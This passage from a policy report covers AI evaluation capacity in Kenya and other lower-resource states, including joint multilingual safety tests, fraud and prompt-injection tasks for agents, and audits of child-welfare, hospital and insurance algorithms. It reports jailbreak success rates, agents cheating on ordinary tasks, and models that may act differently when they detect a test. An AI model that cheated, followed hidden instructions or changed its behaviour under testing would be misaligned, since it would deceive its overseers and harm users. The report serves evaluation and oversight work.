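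A donor that offers only computing power would therefore leave most of the work unfunded. The network still considers it an open question what evaluators should do first when they cannot afford everything. For a health service, the questions written by native speakers and the clinicians' scores seem the last things to cut, because everything else depends on them.

### Current safety results for open-weight models

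Published tests can help the ministry choose a base model, and recent ones give it reason to be careful. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cybersecurity and biology tasks, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not complete the cybersecurity test on it.

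In Gray Swan's November competition, attackers succeeded most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from the American company Nvidia. They succeeded in 11.4% of attempts against it, compared with 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model, and 2.8% overall. These rates understate the risk because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one in ten attempts would succeed about 70% of the time against Nemotron and 3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra. Real attempts are not independent, since some attackers are much more skilled than others.

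Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, cheat to complete ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the four open-weight models tested cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Closed models had both the lowest rate, 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the two highest, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has only 25 scenarios, so the uncertainty intervals are wide. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

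The cheating results matter less for a chatbot that only answers questions than for one that can book appointments or change patient records. The refusal results matter more, but they partly reflect how Artificial Analysis runs the models. It tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models locally, without separate safety filters. This gives a fair picture of what a determined attacker would face, but it doesn't show how an open-weight model would perform behind good filters, which the ministry would have to add itself. The French company Mistral presents this as an advantage. It told Axios that organisations using its models can build in the controls that their own setting requires (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026), though this is true only of organisations with the staff to do it.

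### Altered models, recognised tests and rare expertise

A good test result for the original weights does not carry over to a fine-tuned copy, and some people remove a model's safeguards on purpose. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that removing safeguards has uncertain results in the largest models and often makes them perform worse, and that an altered model can behave quite differently from the original. The ministry cannot prevent people from altering models elsewhere, but it can restrict who may replace the weights on its own server and check regularly that the checksum still matches.

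A model may also behave differently when a message suggests that it is being tested. The network advises testers to report any mention of testing in a model's output, but warns that a model may detect a test even when its output doesn't mention one. Realistic messages reduce the problem. After launch, the ministry can compare failure rates in real conversations with those in the test, and a large gap would be a warning, whatever its cause.

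Tests for biological, chemical or cyber danger are beyond most ministries because few people can write the questions or judge the answers. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark for dangerous chemistry that Scale AI built with advice from US government specialists. Scale signed the research agreement in February 2025 and announced this first benchmark 20 months later. Developers can also test how dangerous an altered model might become. For OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), researchers trained the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The altered model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time.

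A ministry can reuse such findings when they concern the exact model it plans to run, but they go out of date quickly. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that a British and American study in July 2026 gave Kimi K3 a score of 32.2% for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. Moonshot AI released the weights of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, less than four months later, and the July score does not apply to it.

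## Kenya in the joint tests run by national AI institutes

Kenya has tested AI models jointly with richer countries through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which also published the guidance on automated evaluation. Until late 2025 the network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are government institutes or offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* describes Kenya as the first and only African country at the launch.

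Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found three joint exercises that the network had published by October 2026.

| Date | What the members tested | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Two models' safeguards in ten languages, and a separate cybersecurity part | Singapore and Japan (languages), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) |
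| July 2025 | AI agents' handling of fraud and sensitive information, and a separate cybersecurity part | Singapore (fraud and information), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) |

The first exercise was a pilot. The American part covered 14 languages and found that Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but no African institute had a documented role in that analysis.

Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests. The second exercise used Gemma 2, for example, while the midwives' assistant in Zanzibar runs Gemma 4. The scores are therefore little help to a government choosing a model today. The exercises are more useful as a record of how to test models in several languages and which countries did which parts of the work.

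### Safeguards in ten languages

The February 2025 exercise tested whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, were as safe in other languages as in English. According to *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the organisers started with 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The institutes then used human and machine translation to produce more than 6,000 prompts in nine other languages, and native speakers checked the results.

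Singapore used its Moonshot software to run the prompts on both models. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Staff at the institutes then scored the answers in the languages they knew, and their judgments overrode the third model's when the two differed. Kenya scored the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them.

On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. The gap between the two models was unusually large in Kiswahili, at up to 31 percentage points. At least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the Kiswahili jailbreaking prompts. Results were similar in Japanese and Korean, so weak safeguards were not limited to languages with little training data.

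Vij and colleagues call the models, Mistral and Gemma, A and B and do not say which is which. A Kenyan ministry choosing between the two would have learned that the choice could make a large difference to safety in Kiswahili, but not which to choose.

The Kenyan team's written observations are more useful than the averages. Some answers gave partial instructions for an illegal activity before stating that it was illegal. In one case, a model said it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it. Other answers were in English, mixed the two languages or repeated the question. Such faults could easily affect a health service, although none of the prompts concerned medical advice.

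The judge model disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). Kiswahili was not among the six, but Japan's results show that a judge model can agree with people at a high rate and still miss failures.

For one model, people found 30 of 400 Japanese answers unacceptable, and the judge caught only 11 of them. It raised no false alarms, so it disagreed with people about acceptability on just 19 answers, or 4.75%. For the other model, it caught 41 of 81 unacceptable answers. Kenya's section does not give these counts, so the low rate of disagreement in Kiswahili does not show that the judge was good at finding unsafe answers. The Kenyan team found that the judge misread some Kiswahili answers. It recorded one that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not being a refusal.

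The disagreement rates may also be too low. Japan's team points out that the people scoring the answers could see the judge's decisions, which may have influenced them. Most languages had few scorers, and the results come from a single run.

Canada's team found another problem while testing in Cantonese. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help with copyright infringement, but it concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright expired in 2016, so it no longer described anything illegal there. A good translation could not have fixed this. Kenya would have similar difficulties with prompts written for another country about tax, land or mobile money.

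### Kenya's fraud tasks

Kenya had more influence over the content of the July 2025 exercise, which tested AI agents that could use tools such as email or file search. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, along with simulated tools for the agents to use. Among the institutes not leading the exercise, only Kenya's and France's contributed new tasks. Kenya's made up about 6% of the 156 tasks in each language. Kenya's staff also translated the full set into Kiswahili and scored the results.

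The tasks covered three situations. In some, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal money or data. In the rest, the user made a harmless request that an agent could easily mishandle, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password. The table shows how many tasks each agent passed in Kiswahili, calculated from the percentages in Kenya's section.

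| Type of task | Tasks | Passed by the larger, closed model | Passed by the smaller, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for help with fraud | 64 | 25 | 12 |
| User asks for sensitive information | 29 | 6 | 0 |
| Hidden instruction to commit fraud | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Hidden instruction to leak information | 25 | 17 | 12 |
| Harmless request that is easy to mishandle | 25 | 18 | 7 |
| Total | 156 | 79 (51%) | 31 (20%) |

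The smaller model, which is closer to what a lower-resource state could run on its own server, passed only one task in five. It did not properly refuse any of the 29 malicious requests for sensitive information. Its low score partly reflects a lack of skill, because an agent also failed if it could not complete a harmless task or refused to try. The organisers also used few safeguards around the models, so a service with good filters might do better. The result still matters for a ministry planning to let a small model handle patient records.

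The larger model made dangerous mistakes too. It agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented.

The two models together passed about 40% of tasks in English and 35% in Kiswahili. The exercise used so few tasks, and ran them only once, that chance could explain the difference. It is therefore much stronger evidence that these agents were unsafe in both languages than that Kiswahili speakers were at greater risk.

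Automatic scoring of the agents worked badly. Seah and colleagues found that the two judge models disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most types of risk. In Kiswahili, one judge disagreed on about 38% of tasks and the other on about 42%. People gave the agents a pass on only 35% of the Kiswahili tasks, so a rule that failed every task would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time, provided that few tasks were impossible to score. By this measure, both judges did slightly worse than the rule.

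The judges were usually too lenient. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question, people counted this as a failure because the agent had already started to help, but the judges sometimes passed it. In one task, the judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

Disagreement was much higher than in February, but the two exercises are hard to compare. An agent's sequence of actions is more difficult to judge than a single answer, and the exercises used different models and languages. The organisers had also moved the judges' verdicts off the main scoring sheet so that they would not influence people, which may have exposed disagreements that the earlier method hid. Kenya's team recommended training judge models for Kiswahili and investing in more people who can score answers in the language.

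### Who designed the tests and who ran them

A country can take part in a joint test without controlling it. Adan and colleagues, of Oxford, the University of the Witwatersrand and the Centre for AI Security and Access, distinguish two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, which measures to use and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test depends on.

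They also divide design authority into framework authority and content authority. An institute with framework authority sets the rules, such as what counts as harm. An institute with content authority supplies tasks or languages under someone else's rules. Kenya gained content authority in the agentic exercise by writing fraud tasks, but Singapore wrote the scoring guides, ran the tasks and led the analysis.

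Three researchers each coded every case and then settled their disagreements. For the joint exercises, they produced one record per institute per exercise. This gave 29 records rather than 30 because the United States did not take part in the third exercise. Seven records list no role because the pilot's report names only its three leaders, leaving 22 with a known role. The table gives the roles in the other two exercises.

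| Member | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Language work | Designed new tasks, language work |
| Canada | Language work | Language work |
| France | Designed new parts, language work | Designed new tasks, ran models |
| South Korea | Language work | Designed new parts, ran models |
| Australia | Designed new parts, ran models | Designed new parts, ran models |
| European Union | Discussion and analysis | Ran models |
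| Japan | Led, ran models | Language work |
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Analysis | Did not take part |

In all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running a model in any exercise. In the agentic exercise, Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea contributed substantially to the design without leading, and all but Kenya also ran models.

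The joint exercises therefore provide less evidence of Kenya's abilities than proficiency testing does of a medical laboratory's, because the laboratory has to run the test itself. The exercises showed that Kenyan staff could write fraud tasks and judge answers in Kiswahili, but not whether Kenya's institute could carry out an evaluation from start to finish.

This does not mean that richer members shut Kenya out. Adan and colleagues used only published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work. They call a role "not documented" when nobody reported it, so Kenya may have run models without saying so. Canada, a rich country, had a very similar role, so poverty alone cannot explain the pattern. Either country may have agreed to specialise in languages because that was the most useful thing it could offer.

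Cost probably doesn't explain the February exercise. Gemma 2 27B is slightly smaller than the 30-billion-parameter model in the health ministry example, so one rented server could run it. At 300 tokens per answer and 50 tokens a second, Gemma would need about 70 minutes to answer all 699 prompts in Kiswahili. The organisers published the prompts and scoring measures on Moonshot, so Kenya could probably repeat the test now without Singapore's help if an engineer could spend a few weeks on it. The agentic exercise would be harder to repeat because one of the agents was a closed model.

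Running the tests would give Kenya practice and could also make the scoring in Kiswahili more reliable. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, but India is not a member of the network and Kenya did not control the scoring. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their records cannot show that this division of work caused the errors. Still, somebody who speaks Kiswahili and can change the judge's instructions is more likely to fix the problem than somebody who can do only one.

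The proposed remedy is for each participant to lead at least one type of task, including its measures and scoring. Participants should also get direct access to models and computing power, under written terms that last several years, and be free to publish separately. Kenya only partly met the first condition, because it wrote tasks but did not lead a type of task or set the scoring.

### African teams that controlled their own tests

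Adan and colleagues applied the same questions to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, chosen from more than 200 possible sources. Kenya's roles in the multilingual and agentic exercises count as two of the 12.

| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of the African team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | Multilingual joint exercise | None |
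| Outsiders | Outsiders | American study of medical models; Spanish study of ultrasound scans | Not assessed |
| Partly Kenya | Outsiders | Agentic joint exercise | Minimal |
| African team | Outsiders | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| African team | Nobody, as no models were run | Kenyan critique of HealthBench; Rwandan review of AI in universities | Only over their own analysis |
| African team | Partly the African team | InkubaLM | Partial |
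| African team | African team | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | High |

The Spanish study shows why hardware is only part of the problem. Hospitals in five African countries provided ultrasound scans of 120 patients, and researchers in Barcelona did all the analysis on a single ordinary graphics card. The African sites could have afforded the same card, but Adan and colleagues say the sites lacked the combination of expertise, institutional support and authority needed to do the evaluation themselves.

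Only two teams fully controlled both the design and the infrastructure. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied how much recorded speech a model needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A grant from the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, paid for about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors. Sunbird decided what to study and published the results and models itself. SAfriSenti, a project by South African universities, collected more than 115,000 tweets in five Southern African languages to test how well models recognise positive and negative opinions. It had no dedicated funding and relied on university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers.

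Both cases show that an African team can run a good evaluation cheaply, but they are less convincing as examples for government oversight. Neither team tested whether a system was safe, and both were largely testing models they had trained or adapted themselves. A health ministry also needs to be independent of the company whose model it is testing, a problem these projects did not face.

The classification also depends on how the researchers treat grants. They count a charity's grant as infrastructure that the team controls, because the charity cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they count free credits from a cloud company as only partial control. The distinction is reasonable, but Sunbird's work still depends on the grant being renewed. Under a stricter rule, SAfriSenti might be the only project in the top group. Two of the researchers work at the University of the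 Witwatersrand, one of the universities behind SAfriSenti.

Adan and colleagues admit that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly a matter of definition. They define independence to include being able to run and repeat a test, so a team without infrastructure could never score highly. More informatively, control over design never gave a team more than partial independence unless the team also controlled the infrastructure. There were only 12 projects, so even this pattern needs checking before it is treated as a general rule.

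### Kenya's institute and its agreement with Anthropic

Kenya's AI Safety Institute seems to have more lasting support than these projects, which all relied on temporary resources such as grants and free credits. Adan and colleagues report that it has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no public record of dedicated computing power. They do not give its budget or number of staff, but they estimate that it had four co-authors on each of the two joint reports, compared with 12 from Singapore. Author counts are a poor measure of staffing, but these suggest that a small group did most of Kenya's work on the exercises.

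The government is looking for more partners. On 22 September 2026 it signed a joint declaration with Anthropic in New York, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). The declaration covers skills, research, AI safety and evaluation, and the use of AI in public services such as education and health. Ministries and agencies can make specific agreements with Anthropic under it. Kenyan law will govern any use of government data, and the declaration does not change Kenya's authority over its public data.

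Kenya is working with Australia, the United Kingdom and other countries on a separate declaration about cooperation on AI safety. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that Kenya's role will focus on protecting children.

The agreement with Anthropic could help Kenya's evaluators, who need the company's cooperation to test its closed models in any depth. Such agreements are also common among the network's richer members. Japan's institute signed one with Anthropic in October 2025, according to BABL AI's *Anthropic Expands Global Public-Sector Footprint With Japan AI Safety Agreement* (2025). Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation* describes another, which provides for joint safety evaluations with Australia's institute. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also names the British and American institutes among the outside organisations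 that have tested its models.

But the declaration may create a conflict of interest, because it covers both the evaluation of AI and its use in public services. Anthropic could end up training Kenyan evaluators, supplying the models they test and selling those models to the ministries that rely on the evaluators' findings. Evaluators who expected to lose access after a critical report might soften their findings unprompted. The risk is greater for Kenya than for Britain, which has run models in all three joint exercises and could more easily continue without one company's help.

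Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, represents the country both in the testing network and in its dealings with AI companies. He attended the network's launch and witnessed the signing of the declaration. Citizen Digital's *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation* reports that he also met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Silicon Valley. Small governments often give one person several jobs, and nothing suggests that Thigo has acted improperly. But the person responsible for attracting AI companies should not also decide whether to publish unfavorable test results for their products.

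Rwanda has had a similar debate about its own agreement with Anthropic. In Devex's *Is Anthropic building Rwanda's AI future or its dependence?*, the law professor Anupam Chander calls the agreement a positive step for building capacity in Africa, but warns Rwanda to make sure Anthropic does not misuse the country's data.

Help from developers has already created close ties between them and African evaluators. Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. African researchers led its design, but OpenAI provided free credits and several co-authors worked there. The results may well be sound, and the team published them independently, but the companies could have ended the work by withdrawing access. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published terms of the programmes that gave African projects credits or computing power. They found that none renewed automatically,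 and that none of the commercial programmes published its rules on what researchers may publish.

Kenya can settle most of these points in the specific agreements that its ministries have yet to make. Each agreement could guarantee access for several years, even after an unfavourable result, and let the institute publish without the company's approval. The institute could also pay for its tests of Anthropic's models with public money or a charity's grant, and disclose the agreement whenever it reports on those models or a competitor's.

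## Audits of deployed AI systems paid for by development funders

The national institutes' joint exercises tested models but not the public services that governments build with them. Some governments in poorer countries already use algorithms to decide which families a social worker should visit or what a household pays for health care. Outsiders have rarely checked how well these systems work, and development banks and aid agencies paid for some of the checks that have been done.

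*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) gives the fullest account of these audits. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write for the Eticas Foundation, whose commercial arm sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. They disclose both interests. Their main recommendation, that funders should require audits, would bring work to companies like theirs, so it needs checking against independent evidence.

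### Fewer than twenty published audits in ten years

Galdon Clavell and Magaard count an audit only if it is structured and independent, documents its findings, and examines a single system that is in use or close to it. They include second-party audits, which the system's owner or funder commissions, and third-party audits by outsiders, but exclude readiness reviews, advocacy and investigative journalism.

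By one count, fewer than twenty audits were published in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia, or 10 to 15 by the strictest definition. Researchers had documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. The count included no published audits from Sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean.

The total is rough. The paper describes only six published audits individually, and a development bank commissioned one of them, in Brazil. University researchers in Argentina examined a system for predicting teenage pregnancy, and a court ordered an examination of facial recognition in Buenos Aires. The other three were academic tests of commercial face and speech recognition on Indian users. The total also excludes lighter reviews. GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory, has reviewed more than a dozen public-sector models since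 2021, and Eticas itself assessed 13 systems for Germany's development agency. Including these would take the total past twenty, but audits would still be rare.

### The unreleased audit of a child-welfare model

In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a model that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country, which Eticas does not name for confidentiality reasons. An international institution had funded the system and prompted the audit. The model combined 280 variables from seven official sources, including the census, school records and criminal records. Each month it listed children for local childhood offices in pilot areas to prioritise.

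The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that separated them from their family, but the government described the score as the child's risk of harm. The developers chose this measure from five options because the model could predict it best. Many abused children never enter such a programme, because it has no room, a judge decides otherwise or nobody reports the abuse.

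The model's advertised AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.94. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen child who was separated has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Because separation affects only about 3 in 1,000 children, a model that ranks children well can still produce a list consisting mostly of false alarms. AUC also does not measure how many cases the model misses once officials set a threshold for alerts. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that the rarity of separation inflated the AUC, but this is not quite right, since AUC compares one separated child with one other child, however large the two groups are.

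At the threshold in use, the model detected 73% of cases in which children were separated from their families. Among 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated, and the model would detect about 219 of them and miss about 81. The offices received alerts for children with scores in the top 5%. The table is illustrative and assumes exactly 5,000 alerts per 100,000 children, because the paper does not give the share of alerts that were correct.

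| | Separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only about 4% of the alerts would be true cases. That is still far better than chance, because 5,000 children picked at random would include about 15 true cases. A social worker could reasonably use such a list to decide whom to visit first, but not to justify removing a child or ignoring a family that is not on it.

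The 73% also gives no information about abused children whom the authorities never separated from their families. The table counts them as "not separated", even if they needed help more than anyone on the list.

### Bias after removing indigenous status

The developers deliberately left indigenous status out of the model, but its predicted risk was still about 28% higher for indigenous children than for others. A model that uses income and education can give indigenous children higher scores if their families tend to live in poorer districts and have less schooling. Eticas found that predicted risk rose as parents' education and the income of their municipality fell. Children with a relative who had been through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to be rated high-risk.

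A higher average score does not prove that the model was wrong about indigenous children. They may have been separated more often, either because they needed more protection or because officials treated their families more harshly. The paper doesn't report missed cases or false alarms for each group, which would help show whether the model was less accurate for indigenous children. Even those figures would not show whether the past separations were fair. Leaving out indigenous status did not remove the disparity and made it harder for officials to monitor, so the auditors recommended recording indigenous status for evaluation only.

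Some low scores were also suspect. The model rated children who were citizens as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, but many migrant children had no national identity number and were probably underrepresented in the records. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children for whom there was no data on their parents, although the developers had excluded both groups from training and testing.

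Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Outsiders therefore cannot check its findings and have to rely on Eticas, which is campaigning for more audits. Eticas does not know whether the institutions adopted any of its recommendations.

### The published audit of Robot Laura

The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) commissioned Eticas to audit a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate, and published the audit as *Robô Laura* (2021). By 2021 the system had analysed more than 8.6 million consultations at 40 hospitals and clinics. Its developers trained the model on about 121,000 hospital stays to predict death in hospital from vital signs, age, sex, location in the hospital and length of stay.

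Earlier research had reported an AUC of 0.961 for the best method tested on this task, compared with 0.697 for a standard early-warning score. The audit's main purpose was to compare results between groups of patients, which none of the earlier studies had done.

Eticas analysed 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil. The system predicted that 31.2% of men and 26.2% of women would die, about twice the actual rates of 17.4% and 12.3%. The developers had deliberately accepted more false alarms to miss fewer dying patients, and the system missed only 5% to 6% of deaths.

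The system performed worse for younger women. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of the alerts for men were correct but only 39.3% of those for women. The system also missed deaths among women of that age at 1.43 times the reference rate, above the auditors' limit of 1.25. The auditors recommended warning hospital staff about this and adjusting the model.

The gap in correct alerts may partly be due to how few young women die in hospital, since false alarms make up a larger share of alerts when deaths are rarer. Rarity alone doesn't explain the higher rate of missed deaths, but that result must be based on very few patients. If half of the records belonged to women, about 177 women died, and the system missed roughly ten of those deaths across all ages. The audit doesn't measure the problem precisely, but it gives hospitals good reason to check their own records of young women.

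The audit was also limited to version 1.0 of the system, which dated from 2017. The IDB says the company was a partner in its programme and took part voluntarily. Companies that expect bad results are probably less willing to volunteer, so published audits may make deployed systems look better than they are.

### Thirteen lighter assessments for GIZ

Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas assessed 13 systems in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with FAIR Forward, a programme run by GIZ, Germany's development agency. The systems included landslide warnings in Rwanda, coffee yield estimates in Uganda and crop maps in India. Five were chatbots or similar tools that answered questions in text on subjects such as farming and government services.

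Eticas does not call these assessments audits. Its staff reviewed documents, code, data and models with each development team, then listed risks and possible fixes. Most of the systems were at an early stage, so they were easy to change. For the Ugandan coffee system, for example, the assessors recommended including more women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before releasing any records.

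One system gave farmers in Kenya and India advice based on a collection of documents. Its developers had worked hard on accuracy, checking answers against prepared questions and having people review sensitive topics. But they had no organised defence against prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile text makes a model ignore its instructions, and no plan for responding to AI failures. It was also unclear who would be responsible for harmful advice, because several organisations supplied the data, model and service.

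Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that every assessment found real risks that the teams could act on, but they do not say how many the teams fixed. A team that followed all the advice earned no certificate and had no better chance of winning a contract or a grant.

### The Kenyan audit that journalists carried out

Sub-Saharan Africa has at least one published audit of a deployed AI system, if journalism counts. *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (Lighthouse Reports, May 2026) describes a test of the model that Kenya's Social Health Authority uses to set insurance premiums. Most Kenyans work informally and have no payslip, so the model estimates a household's means from 43 variables, such as its roofing material and whether it owns a radio. The authority charges 2.75% of the estimate.

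The journalists asked the authority for the formula in August 2025 and got no answer until the ombudsman ordered it to respond. In November the authority disclosed the formula and the variables but not the weight given to each. The journalists then obtained the survey of 17,000 households that the authority had used to train the model. They fitted the formula to 80% of the households and tested it on the rest.

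Lighthouse Reports found that the reconstructed model overestimated the means of 80% of the poorest households and got only 16% right. Of the households in the poorest two-fifths, it placed 39% above that group. Linear regression, the method the authority used, tends to pull predictions towards the middle, so it overcharges many poor people and undercharges many rich ones. One elderly farmer who sometimes skipped meals would have paid more than 2.5 times the correct premium, partly because he owned a radio.

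The team published its code, and academics at three universities reviewed the work. The real model may still differ, because the authority could have made undisclosed adjustments. Bosire's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* reports the authority's reply that the tool is designed to ensure fairness, equity and sustainability, but a tool with those aims can still overcharge the poor.

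The authority had already paid for an evaluation of the model. The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026) reports that the consultancy IDinsight carried it out shortly before the launch in October 2024 and called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The launch went ahead, and the report was not public until the journalists obtained it. A consultancy funded by USAID had advised the health ministry on the original design, so foreign money had also helped to create the system.

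With access to the IDinsight report, the journalists were able to test its proposed corrections. IDinsight had estimated that the corrections would improve predictions for low-income households by 7%. In the journalists' test, the share placed in the correct income band fell from 54% to 47%. The two results are not directly comparable, because IDinsight had also collected new survey data, but the disagreement was a good reason to test the corrections further before relying on them.

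### What carries over to open-weight language models

Most of these systems turn data about a person or a field into a score, rather than generating text as language models do. Auditors can compare the score with what later happened. A chatbot's advice rarely has one measurable outcome, so testers also need written questions and people to judge the answers.

The arithmetic of rare events also applies when a language model sorts messages. Suppose a pregnancy service as busy as PROMPTS received 15,000 messages a day, and 3 in 1,000 described an emergency. A model with the child-welfare system's detection rate would find about 33 of the 45 emergencies and miss about 12. If it sent 5% of the messages to nurses, they would have 750 to read a day.

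Auditors should also check that a model predicts what officials say it does, and that its training and test data cover the people who will use it. Removing a label did not guarantee equal treatment in the child-welfare system, and it will not guarantee it in a language model. A chatbot that never asks about ethnicity could still answer differently depending on a user's name or dialect.

With open weights, auditors would not have to reconstruct a model, as the journalists did in Kenya, provided the auditors could get the fine-tuned version in use and not just the public base model. Auditors would also need records of what happened to the people the system served.

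### Whether money is what is missing

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are rare because nobody has to pay for them, and that people will develop the skills once there is funded demand. This differs from the view of Adan and colleagues that African evaluators mainly lack control over the tests. Each engagement in Eticas's own record happened because a funder chose to pay, not because of a legal duty. To the authors' knowledge, no major development funder makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its AI grants or loans. They propose that funders should:

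- require independent evaluation from design through deployment, in proportion to the system's power over people, and include it in the deployment budget
- evaluate the effects on people, with help from local experts and communities
- add AI risks to the checks they already make on applicants and to their existing impact evaluations
- write publication into the contract before anyone knows the results
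- pay for open tests and data that work with any company's model

They add that countries where the systems operate should have the skills themselves, because otherwise the new rules would mostly create work for foreign auditors.

Requirements can work when people must meet them to get something they want. After leading medical journals refused in 2005 to publish unregistered trials, registrations tripled within two years. Compliance with rules on free access to research reached more than 80% once funders tied grant payments to it. By contrast, New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered published one. An audit requirement is therefore likely to achieve little unless the funder can withhold money.

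Paying for an evaluation does not ensure that anyone will see or use it, as the child-welfare and Kenyan cases show. A funder that backed a system may be embarrassed by its failure, so the funder is poorly placed to decide alone what to publish. A contract could let the auditor publish the findings, with personal data removed, after a fixed period for corrections.

Lack of access can be an obstacle that more money would not remove. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare algorithm in the Indian state of Telangana, but was denied access to the system and could publish only its method and human rights findings. In Buenos Aires, a court provided access to a system that the law restricted to searching for people on a fugitive list. The examination showed that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. Funders can require access to systems they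 pay for, but it may take a court or an ombudsman to make a government cooperate when it pays for the system itself.

The paper also weakens its own contrast between money and capacity by calling state capacity "the binding constraint". State capacity here means the ability to act on what a system predicts. A landslide warning, for example, is useless if nobody can take it to the village. A ministry that cannot act on a warning may also be unable to act on an audit.

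Chile offers some support for the idea that demand builds skills. Índice LATAM's *Ethical Algorithms* describes an effort to include bias reviews in public purchases of AI, and a transparency guide that officials piloted on seven algorithms with support from the IDB's innovation arm. The World Privacy Forum (2024) describes a project to audit a model for mental-health claims at Chile's social security agency. In March 2022 the IDB also published *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems*, a guide by the Chilean law professor Aránguiz Villagrán. But Chile is richer than most lower-resource states and already had strong universities, so it may have needed less help to begin.

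Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026) reports that Chile's transparency council asked 18 public institutions about their automated systems, including any audits of them, and found that information was missing.

A new fund will provide a better test of whether money or skill is scarcer. The Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) announced $60 million from Gates, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation to evaluate AI health tools in low- and middle-income countries. It cites a review of 86 randomised trials of such tools between 2018 and 2023, only four of which took place in these countries. The funders promise open access to all the findings.

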